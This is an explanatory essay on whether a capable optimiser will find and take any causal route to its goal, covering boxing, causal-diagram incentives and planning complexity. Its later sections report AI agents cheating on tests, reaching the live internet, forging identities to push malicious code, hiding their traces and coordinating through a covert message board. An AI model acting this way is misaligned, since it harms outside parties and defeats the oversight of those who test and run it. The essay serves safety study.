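# Long causal chains and the claim that a powerful optimiser will find any route to its objective

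## The argument and its three claims

A long-running question in AI safety is how much contact with the world a powerful AI system would need in order to change it. According to one argument, very little would be enough, because a sufficiently capable system can find and use any chain of causes and effects that leads from its output to an outcome it is optimising for, however long or roundabout the chain is. On this view, a program that can only print text could get a factory built, because people read text and build factories. The argument bears most directly on proposals to make a powerful AI safe by limiting what it can touch, for example by giving it no robot body, no internet connection, and perhaps only a screen with one person in front of it.

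An optimiser is a process that selects actions or designs by how highly their expected results score on some measure, which is its objective whether or not its designers intended it. A chess program is a modest optimiser that compares moves and selects the one with the best expected position. An AI system's output channel is whatever it can emit that affects anything outside it, such as text, code or motor commands. A chess program's channel carries only moves. A route, or causal path, is a sequence of causes and effects that leads from the output to an outcome, and each step in it is a link. For example, somebody reading a message and somebody signing a contract are two of the links between the printed text and the factory.

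### The inference

Written out, the argument runs like this.

1. The system selects its outputs by how highly their expected results score on its objective.
2. Some route leads from the system's outputs to a certain outcome (the existence claim).
3. A capable enough system can find such a route and carry it through (the reach claim).
4. The system would in fact take the route, because taking it scores higher on the objective than anything else the system has found (the use claim).
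5. So a capable enough system will take the route and, barring bad luck, bring the outcome about.

Nothing in the first line of the argument favours ordinary routes over strange ones. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky once isolated this feature by imagining an Outcome Pump, a machine that produces a stated outcome by any means. The rest of the argument depends on three claims that are easy to treat as one: that a route to the objective exists, that the optimiser will find it, and that the optimiser will take it.

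A bicycle with a four-digit combination lock shows how the three claims differ. Some setting of the dials opens the lock, so a route to stealing the bicycle exists, unless the mechanism has rusted solid. Reach fails for a passer-by with one minute to spare, because trying all 10,000 settings at two seconds each takes about five and a half hours. Reach holds for the owner's flatmate, who knows the number and could ride off in ten seconds, but use fails because she would rather keep the friendship and so leaves the bicycle where it is.

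The claims also need different evidence. Whether a route exists depends on what physics and institutions allow. Whether the system can reach it also depends on what the system knows, how long it has, and who is working against it. Whether the system will use it depends on its objective and on what else it could do instead.

### The written version

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its main written form in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). It lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability, would by default kill everyone. In the second item, Yudkowsky claims that an AI "will not find it difficult" to work its way up to overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure, as long as its cognitive powers are "sufficiently high" and it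 can affect the world through some "medium-bandwidth" channel.

That sentence covers the claims of existence and reach. He supports existence with physics. Analyses of nanotechnology, his usual example, give lower bounds on what is attainable, and he thinks those bounds are enough to establish the claim. The claim of reach depends on the phrase about difficulty.

Yudkowsky's second item deliberately leaves out the claim that a system would use such a route. It describes how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone "if it didn't want to not do that", and he argues for that condition in his introduction. There he appeals to orthogonality, the thesis that intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so a clever system is not automatically a kind one. He also appeals to instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals are served by the same intermediate steps, such as gaining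 resources and getting rid of whoever might interfere. Finally, he holds that there are deep technical obstacles to giving a system the right goals. Readers can therefore accept the second item and still reject the prediction of catastrophe if they think developers will build systems whose objectives rank such routes low.

Yudkowsky does not say how wide a medium-bandwidth channel is, and his other remarks set different requirements. In the third item, he counts as dangerous any system that is smart enough to treat people "as manipulable machinery" and has a two-way channel to them. In a note under the tenth, he says that a system much smarter than people probably needs only to produce outputs that people look at, especially if it was trained on terabytes of internet text and so knew a great deal about people before its first message. Taken literally, this second version does not require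 the system to receive replies. It is the bolder claim, and the only one of the two that he qualifies with "probably".

Specialists have mostly accepted the second item but worried about its wording. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how eight members of the team rated the whole list in 2022, and the second item was among those that drew the most agreement. One of the eight added that much depended on the phrase "sufficiently high". Another said that it depended a lot on what "medium-bandwidth" means and on how carefully people monitor the system. This person thought a text-only channel would probably be enough if the system advised many people who tended to defer to it and nobody was being very careful, but doubted that a takeover would happen the way Yudkowsky has in mind. The sample is small and comes from one company, and the respondents noted that people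 often agreed with a statement on the list without agreeing about how much danger followed from it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of the list, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he grants that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future. He doubts the sudden leap to nanotechnology because he expects weaker systems to have transformed research, or killed people in more mundane ways, well before then. He also objects to how Yudkowsky reasons about the existence claim, which has the form "there is some route" (an existential quantifier, in logic). Christiano finds Yudkowsky suitably open-minded about what some future AI might think of to cause trouble, but much less so about what some future researcher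 might think of to make a safety technique work. This is a good objection, because an argument that gives weight to unknown routes should also give some weight to unknown defences.

If "sufficiently high" ability simply means enough ability to find the route, then the reach claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any system that someone might build. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reappraisal of the list four years on, makes this criticism more generally. It grants that an arbitrarily powerful AI would kill everyone if its builders failed to align it, but objects that most of the list's concrete-sounding arguments depend on underspecified adjectives such as "sufficiently powerful". To have any content, the reach claim has to specify a level of ability, a channel and a length of time, and ability has to be measured by something other than success at the task in question.

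### The extreme version

A much stronger version of the argument has circulated by word of mouth. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson recorded it in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In this version, an AI is kept in a "box", where its only contact with the world is a conversation. It makes a remark that leads the listener to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could understand, which ends in nanofactories capable of killing everyone.

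Heninger and Johnson call the tone-of-voice story ridiculous. They argue that somewhere along the chain it runs into chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, and that no intelligence could make the predictions the plan needs. In a note on their page, which dates from March 2023, they say they had found no written example of the story and were relying on "oral tradition in a community that doesn't value oral tradition". They also say that it is not a crux for many people, so refuting it may mean refuting something that hardly anybody relies on.

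The story still needs an answer because the general argument, with its phrase "however long or roundabout", covers even routes that depend on a tone of voice. The story also shows the difference between existence and reach more clearly than the bicycle lock does. There may well be a remark that would set off a disaster in tonight's particular circumstances, since chance remarks often start quarrels and marriages. Heninger and Johnson deny that anything could identify that remark beforehand. With a chain this long, the existence claim is very easy to accept, but it gives almost no support to the claim about reach.

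### One act or many

The two versions need separate assessment because they involve different kinds of steering. In open-loop steering, an optimiser acts once and relies on prediction for everything that follows. In closed-loop steering, it observes results along the way and corrects course. The boxed AI's remark is an extreme case of open-loop steering, since everything after it depends on that single act. The written version allows closed-loop steering, because a system that sends emails and reads the answers can drop a correspondent who grows suspicious, try another, and choose each message based on the last reply.

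Feedback can greatly improve the odds of finding a route. On some cheap combination locks, a dial under tension gives slightly when it reaches the right digit. A thief who can feel this needs at most ten tries per dial, or forty for four dials, where a blind search might take 10,000. The combination is the same in both cases, so the existence claim is unaffected, but feedback cuts the time needed to reach it from an afternoon to a minute and a half.

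Heninger and Johnson recognise this and give the weather as an example. Nobody can predict it more than about ten days ahead, but people can partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions daily to keep up with the growing uncertainty. Readers made similar points in comments on their companion post, *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023). One wrote that intelligence is less about predicting things in isolation than about acting to push events in an intended direction. Another accepted that chaotic systems are steerable, "but only with ongoing intervention", since control ends when the controller loses its connection to the system. A third suggested that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. That suggestion matters for the written version, which leaves the optimiser free to choose among routes. For example,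 an email ordering goods from a supplier starts a fairly long chain, but the goods usually arrive because the supplier's staff correct mistakes along the way.

Unlike a single remark, closed-loop steering requires input as well as output, and lasting contact that people may notice and cut off. Refuting the extreme version therefore does not refute the written version, and some defences against the written version, such as watching the channel and closing it at the first sign of trouble, would be useless against the extreme one if anything could carry it out.

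### What limits on access can do

If the argument holds, limiting what an AI can touch gives little safety, yet a good deal of current advice rests on such limits. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) tells policymakers to concentrate on where an AI system is deployed, its permissions, and its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its environment offers. It focuses on these outside factors because researchers still understand too little about how a system's own capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control. It advises considering every action that an affordance could enable before granting it. If the argument is right, nobody can consider them all, because they include harmless-looking actions whose effects arrive many links later. The playbook also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly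 informed users into granting further affordances and permissions, in which case the route runs through the person who controls the limits. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, also from Apollo Research, states the general principle that to control an AI system's effects, people need to act on the causal chain that leads to them. They can do so only for chains they know about, or at a point, such as the output channel, that every chain must pass through.

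The alternative is to work on the objective, which researchers call alignment. They use "control" for measures meant to hold whatever the objective turns out to be. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the thesis, which it attributes to the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that control without alignment is sufficient to mitigate risk. The three claims show where the two camps could disagree. If the existence and reach claims both hold for narrow channels, safety depends on making the use claim false, which means getting the objective right. If the reach claim fails for the channels and levels of ability that people will actually have to deal with, restrictions are very useful. Their value may also lie somewhere in between. With two more dials, the bicycle lock still has a combination that opens it, but trying every setting takes 23 days, and the owner will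 probably come back in that time.

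## Why choosing actions by their outcome favours no particular route

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky describes the Outcome Pump, a device that selects purely by result. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a stated outcome occurs. If the owner connects the pump to a coin, asks for heads and tosses the coin, the coin comes up heads. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if the owner asks for something too improbable, the machine breaks down before the outcome happens.

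The owner can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If the chance of a reset is 99% after heads and 1% after tails, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times out of 100.

In Yudkowsky's story, the owner uses a wheelchair and cannot get into a burning building to rescue his mother. The pump does not take instructions in English, so he holds up her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has a regret button, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. Because he never presses it, that history scores as well as one in which he had no regrets.

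Suppose the owner had foreseen the explosion and ruled out any outcome that scatters the building over too large a volume. In that version his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding exceptions, but Yudkowsky argues that "there are too many possible paths through Time" for anybody to list the bad ones. In a note from May 2024 he stresses that the story is not about an AI. He wrote it to show how much goes into a person's judgement of outcomes, and so how much builders would have to get into an AI's objective. The story also separates choosing a result from choosing a way of getting it, which people usually do together.

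The pump favours no route, but this means less than the story suggests, because it does not make all routes equally likely. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters would carry the mother thirty metres away one time in ten, and an explosion would throw her the same distance one time in a million. The pump gives both histories the same chance of a reset, so it does not change their relative odds, and rescues still outnumber explosions by 100,000 to one. An explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if it throws her further and the owner's settings favour the extra distance by a factor of more than 100,000. An owner who asked only for his mother to be thirty metres away within twenty minutes would probably see an ordinary rescue.

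An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring action lacks this protection. The pump samples from what might have happened anyway, whereas a maximiser compares the available actions by their expected results, regardless of how rarely anyone takes them.

### How length affects the choice

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the action with the highest expected utility. For an action a, that is

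EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a, and U(o) is the score of that outcome. Nothing in the formula counts the links between a and o. A designer could write a different kind of objective that scores the route as well, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops one that counts only the effects carried along chosen causal paths. With an objective that scores only where things end up, however, length can matter only through probability, cost and delay.

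Probability is usually the most important of these. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) calculate a plan's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each sequence of events that reaches the goal, then adding the results. In their sandcastle example, an attempt to build the castle succeeds one time in four, or one time in two if a moat already protects the site, and an attempt to dig the moat works half the time. Building straight away therefore has a 1/4 chance of success. Digging first and then building raises it to 3/8, because half the time the moat is there to help. Trying to build twice without digging a moat gives 7/16. Both longer plans are more likely to succeed than the shortest one, and the roundabout plan with the moat ranks second.

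Suppose a maximiser has three routes to an outcome worth 1, where failure is worth 0. The first has a single link that works half the time. The second has two links, which work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, giving 0.72 overall. The third has twelve links at 0.98 each, giving about 0.78. Each link's probability assumes that the earlier links have worked. The maximiser takes the twelve-link route because it is the most likely to succeed. The table adds a version of the long route with less reliable links, and shows what happens if each link carries a penalty of 0.01 or if the maximiser discounts the outcome by 1% per link.

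| Route | Chance of success | After a cost of 0.01 per link | After a discount of 1% per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link at 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
| Two links at 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| Twelve links at 0.98 | 0.785 | 0.665 | 0.696 |
| Twelve links at 0.95 | 0.540 | 0.420 | 0.479 |

Either the cost or the discount alone is enough to make the two-link route the best. So is a small drop in reliability, since at 0.95 per link the long route's chance of success falls to about 0.54. The break-even points are close to the original figures. The twelve-link route is no longer the best if its links work less than 97.3% of the time, if each link's cost is more than about 0.0065, or if the discount is more than about 0.9% per link. A maximiser can choose a long route, but only when the links are very reliable and their cost is very low. The example also treats the probabilities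 as known, although errors in predicting one link can grow along the rest of the chain.

Delay can be treated as another kind of unreliability. A discount of 1% per step ranks these routes in exactly the same order as a 1% chance, at each step, that the whole project ends. Littman and colleagues describe a general conversion that turns any problem about discounted rewards into one about the probability of reaching a goal.

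The number of links also depends on how finely someone describes the route. Sending an email is one link to the sender and dozens to a network engineer, who counts every machine that passes it on. Delivery is equally likely however the links are counted, since one link that works 81% of the time is as reliable as two in a row that each work 90% of the time. An optimiser that avoided long routes would need a rule for counting links, and its choices would depend on that rule. When people say that a plan is too long to work, they usually mean that it has too many links that might fail.

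### What causal diagrams prove

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives part of the argument a mathematical form. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a decision, facts about the world, and a utility, which is the score the agent maximises. An arrow from one item to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

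One example is a system that recommends posts and scores a point for every click. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. It also affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want the system to use only the first route. But users feeling strong emotions may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke those emotions.

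The paper calls this worry an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the recommender shows the posts it would have shown anyway, but the user's opinions become what a different choice of posts would have made them. If this would change the expected number of clicks, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for every optimal policy, given what the agent has observed, where X is the variable in question and U(X_d) is the utility when X alone responds as though the agent had chosen d.

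Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. For example, the user's opinions before the first post affect clicks, but the recommender cannot change them, so there is no control incentive on them. The path can have any number of arrows, which is consistent with the argument's phrase "however long or roundabout".

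A diagram shows which things affect which, but not by how much, so many sets of numbers fit the same diagram. In the theorem, a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one of those sets produces it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier paper in the same line of work, makes this explicit for a closely related incentive, with a criterion that begins "There exists a parameterization". A path therefore means that some set of numbers can produce the incentive, though the actual numbers may not, whereas without a path no set can.

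The incentive can also be too weak to affect what the system does. Suppose that 30% of users click on an ordinary post and 28% on a political one. Suppose also that a political post polarises one user in a thousand, and that polarised users are one percentage point more likely to click on anything. Under the definition, there is an incentive to polarise users, because doing so would bring in about one extra click per 100,000 posts. But the best policy is never to show a political post, since each one directly reduces the chance of a click by two percentage points. Everitt and colleagues point out that their results do not help with comparing the strength of incentives. Applying the results also requires knowing the causal structure in advance. The results do not support the reach claim, because they describe optimal policies and so assume that the agent has already found the best thing to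 do.

The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that a design is safe in one respect than for showing that it is dangerous. The paper suggests rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to the score, and with it the incentive to change opinions, although the system might still change them as a side effect. The theorem rules out very little for an AI system that talks to people and has an objective concerning the wider world, because nearly everything people do could lie on some path from its words to its score.

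### The cost of finding a route

The maximiser in the table was given its routes, but a real system has to find them, and the number of possible routes grows very quickly with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 10^12 different twelve-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would take eleven and a half days to check them all. For twenty-four steps it would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

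Subgoals greatly reduce the search. Suppose the system already knows two intermediate points that a good twelve-step plan goes through, one after four steps and the other after eight. It can then solve three separate four-step problems with 10,000 possible plans each, so it has 30,000 plans to check instead of a trillion. At the same speed, this takes three hundredths of a second. A thief who can feel the dials of a cheap combination lock benefits in the same way, because he can check each digit separately. With a subgoal every four steps, a twenty-four-step plan takes only twice as long to find as a twelve-step one. The claim that an optimiser will find a route "however long" is therefore plausible if it has subgoals all the way along, and much less plausible if it has to search blindly.

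The number of plans that would work also matters. If only one of the 10^12 plans succeeds, a blind search has to try half of them on average. If a million succeed, it needs about a million tries, which takes a second. The existence claim guarantees only one successful plan. So the reach claim is easier to believe for outcomes that can come about in many ways, such as somebody losing their temper, than for outcomes that need one exact sequence of events.

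In *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020) measured how much subgoals reduce search on a small grid. A search that spread outwards from the start visited 49 squares before reaching the goal, but only 26 when given a well-chosen subgoal, a square to aim for first. A more efficient search, guided by distance to the goal, went from 28 squares to 13. These savings are modest because the grid is tiny. In one of the other layouts they studied, no subgoal saved any effort.

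A search method can introduce a preference for short routes even when the objective contains none. Littman and colleagues discuss BURIDAN, a planning program from the 1990s whose task was to find any plan with a high enough chance of success. Its public version used plan size to decide what to examine next, so other things being equal it found short plans before long ones. It also stopped after a fixed number of plans. A faster computer or a different search order would have changed BURIDAN's behaviour without changing its goal, though someone watching it could easily have concluded that the goal favoured simple solutions.

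### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For planning, this growth depends heavily on how much the planner can see. If the planner always knows the exact state of the world, the work grows polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the problem's size. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives the fourth power, where size covers the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the plan. The work can still be enormous, because a world described by one hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 possible states.

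Finding the best plan is much harder when the planner has only partial or noisy information. The problem is then PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most researchers believe none exists. If the plan can go on forever, the problem is undecidable, according to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), so no algorithm can solve every case, even with unlimited time.

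These results concern the hardest cases, and mostly the search for the best possible plan, so they don't rule out the reach claim. An optimiser can often settle for a less than optimal plan. Littman and colleagues show that the undecidable problem becomes NP-complete if the planner considers only plans up to a limited size, at least when the world's states can be listed one by one. Finding such a plan may still take an exponential search, but checking one is quick. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proves that when observations reveal enough about the state of the world, the computation needed for a nearly optimal plan grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. A system that can observe what is happening can therefore plan more easily, as well as correct its mistakes.

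Writers on AI risk disagree about how much computational complexity limits AI. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that it is very unlikely to keep AI weak. He thinks the opposite view ignores the option of adding computing power and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its theorems are mainly about methods that must work on every instance of a problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay replies that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for approximate answers to average cases.

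The commenter's reply is reasonable and compatible with much of what Gwern says. People build factories even though planning in general is PSPACE-hard, so a theorem about the hardest cases cannot show that an AI will fail to build one. But some practical problems really are as hard as they look. One of the 2^128 possible values of a modern encryption key opens a given file, but a computer trying a trillion keys a second would need around 10^19 years to try them all. For that route, the existence claim is certainly true and the reach claim is, as far as anyone knows, false. A sensible attacker would instead ask an employee for the password. That works because the attacker needs only one route that is easy to find, and the reach claim is strongest where there are many kinds of route to choose from.

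### Where subgoals come from

If a system relies heavily on subgoals, its reach depends on how it gets them. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, studied the closely related problem of finding the smallest set of ready-made shortcuts that would let a planner finish within a given number of rounds. This problem is NP-hard, even when every action has a certain result, and it is also hard to get close to the best answer. The paper's approximate methods take more computation than solving the original planning problem, so they are useful for judging other people's shortcuts but not for planning.

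Even a complete list of subgoals may not be enough, because the planner also needs to know the order. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that finding a workable order for known goals can be NP-hard. The number of possible orders rises from six for three subgoals to 1.3 trillion for fifteen, which is slightly more than the number of possibilities in the original search through twelve-step plans.

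In practice, planners rely on rules of thumb. Jinnai and colleagues list several from earlier research, including looking for bottlenecks that connect different regions, recurring fragments of behaviour, and states that often occur in successful attempts. All of these need either a map of the problem or a record of past attempts. Correa and colleagues add that a good subgoal serves many different tasks, like a downtown train station that lies on the way to many places.

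This gives a second reason to believe the thesis of instrumental convergence. Money, influence and computing power are useful for almost any goal, but a planner short of time would also try them first because it can reuse what it knows about getting them in thousands of different plans. An optimiser might therefore come to rely on such subgoals because they reduce the computation needed for planning, even when a more direct route that it didn't find would have scored slightly higher.

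A system that has learned from human writing presumably starts with an enormous stock of subgoals, because people have written down how to register a company, rent a laboratory and win over a sceptical official, often in the right order. Its objective may favour no particular route, but its search will then favour routes that it can put together from steps like these. This helps only a little in predicting what it will do, since familiar steps can make up an unfamiliar plan. If a route includes steps that nobody has ever described, the system has to find its own subgoals, by experiment or by sheer computation, and it again faces a long search.

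## Indirect routes that real optimisers have taken

Search by experiment sometimes finds steps that nobody has described. Engineers saw this in the 1990s, when they began evolving electronic circuits. AI developers saw it on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026, when agents being tested attacked real organisations.

### Circuits that nobody designed

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a batch of random designs, scores each one, and breeds the next batch from the best scorers with small random changes. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used one to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally time the tone against a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any external components. Thompson loaded each candidate on to a real chip and measured its performance there instead of simulating it (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic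 in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996).

After thousands of generations the circuit worked, but no engineer would have designed it that way. Parts of it looked unnecessary, but Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) reports that it performed worse without them. Some of these parts were not connected to the rest of the working circuit. Presumably they affected it through physical properties of the chip that a circuit diagram leaves out. Because the circuits were scored on the chip itself, the algorithm could use effects that a designer would have ignored.

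According to McDaniel's slides on the paper, which share its title, each generation had 50 designs of 1,800 bits, and each new design had two or three bits changed at random. At that rate, 2,000 generations would take 100,000 measurements, a tiny number compared with the roughly 10^542 possible designs. Blind search would have had almost no chance of finding the circuit, but the algorithm found it because designs that separated the tones slightly better than their rivals left more offspring. This gave it feedback on partial progress, as the thief at the bicycle lock has when he can feel each dial give.

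Thompson's algorithm stayed on the chip, but a search that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 went beyond its circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* is their main account of it. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular repeating signal, and used an algorithm to evolve one from a simple arrangement of transistors. The resulting circuit did output a repeating signal, but according to *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), it was behaving more like a radio receiver and picking the signal up from outside rather than generating it. A score based on the output signal would be the same in either case.

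In a text on FoAM's *adaptive machines*, the experimenters attribute this result to the conditions of the search. They built and tested the circuit in a real environment, using parts that had no fixed roles and were sensitive to many kinds of outside influence. They argue that only an unconstrained physical system in the real world could construct a new sensor like this. A simulation would have contained no radio signal unless somebody had programmed one in. The route therefore depended on which outside influences could reach the circuit, which gives some support to people who want to limit an AI system's contact with the world. They could easily overlook a point of contact, though, as nobody had thought of the transistors as an aerial.

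The route was also hard to reconstruct afterwards, because the algorithm had no plan to consult. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Bird and Layzell admitting that even the evolved circuits that kept to the rules were difficult to explain.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts of evolving programs that subverted their makers' intentions or exposed bugs that nobody had noticed. The accounts are good evidence that this happens in many laboratories, but they can't establish how often, because a collection of anecdotes leaves out the runs that produced an ordinary solution or found none.

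### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the designers meant to reward. The evolved radio is an early example. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, searched its own hacking tests for such behaviour, so there are rates as well as anecdotes for recent language models.

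AISI defines cheating as taking actions outside the scope of the task. Every model it examined tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. It gives lower rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%).

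AISI found no clear link between these rates and how capable the models were. This doesn't settle whether more capable models find more unintended routes, as the reach claim implies, because a rate of cheating depends on both how often a model finds a shortcut and how often it takes one it has found. Greater ability could lead models to find more shortcuts while training led them to take fewer, and the two effects can't be separated using the published rates. The rates may also be too low, because the models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

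Most of these routes were probably shorter than the ones the testers had in mind. Breaking into a simulated network may take dozens of steps, whereas copying an answer left in a readable file takes one. Copying is causally direct, though the designers would call it roundabout because it bypasses the skill they wanted to measure. Optimisers seem to take long routes when the short ones fail or appear to be closed. CyberScoop describes one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, in which the model kept trying to cheat, even writing and running code to do so.

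### From the test network to the internet

Anthropic's incidents of 2026 seriously weakened the assumption that test environments are sealed, but the models hardly departed from the expected route. Anthropic's Claude models were taking hacking tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the models gained access to the systems of three organisations. For the most part, the models were doing what the test asked, and the designers were wrong about which systems that would lead them to.

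Anthropic later used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had neither the means nor a reason to attack anybody, so four in 9.2 million is not the chance that a model with an open connection and a hard task will misbehave.

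AISI's own tests later in July came closer to measuring that. It ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, which had to get through a simulated network to reach a target such as a protected piece of data. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs, with other models, produced none.

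In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, submitted the code, and used the identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code. In another case, a member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

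*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a breakdown of the incident on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, reports that no Mythos 5 run with unsanctioned behaviour reached its goal, partly because people were vigilant and platforms had defences, and partly because the agents used up their allowance of text. AISI nonetheless thinks that several runs came close to succeeding.

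AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But the mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Nobody had told them not to use the internet in this way. AISI is unsure when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. This matters for the use claim because an agent that thinks the maintainer is part of the exercise has shown less about what it is willing to do than one that knows he is real.

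### The simulated follow-up

In September AISI reported on simulations that let OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carry out an attack of this kind without touching any live system. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for such an attack. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

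Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how Astra picked a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it, and created false identities. It then submitted harmless contributions and had the false identities post supportive comments, until the simulated reviewer approved the code. AISI had given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the ordinary routes already looked unpromising when the simulation began. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic.

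AISI built the situation behind these percentages to bring out the behaviour, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, so they are weak evidence about ordinary work. OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding tool Codex. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, serious misbehaviour in simulated Codex work was roughly half as common in Astra as in Sol, while milder misbehaviour was almost equally common in both.

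Astra did somewhat better than Sol on everyday tasks and much worse in AISI's simulation. The two findings are compatible, because few coding tasks combine a very hard goal with a record of failure, but they make it difficult to say which model is more prone to taking unsanctioned routes. The LessWrong critique points out that Astra improved most in tests resembling a known incident. In one such test the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to zero, while in realistic work settings it fell by a factor of two or three. The critique suggests that OpenAI may have trained away particular failures without removing their cause.

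### The attack on Hugging Face

The known incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. It began with hacking tests that OpenAI launched in early July 2026. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and prove it by retrieving a flag, a string of secret data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed, using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

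Some of the tasks were impossible, because nobody could exploit the specified weakness. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that the store they installed software from also held traces of other agents, and one agent turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, no more than about 6% of those that OpenAI had launched.

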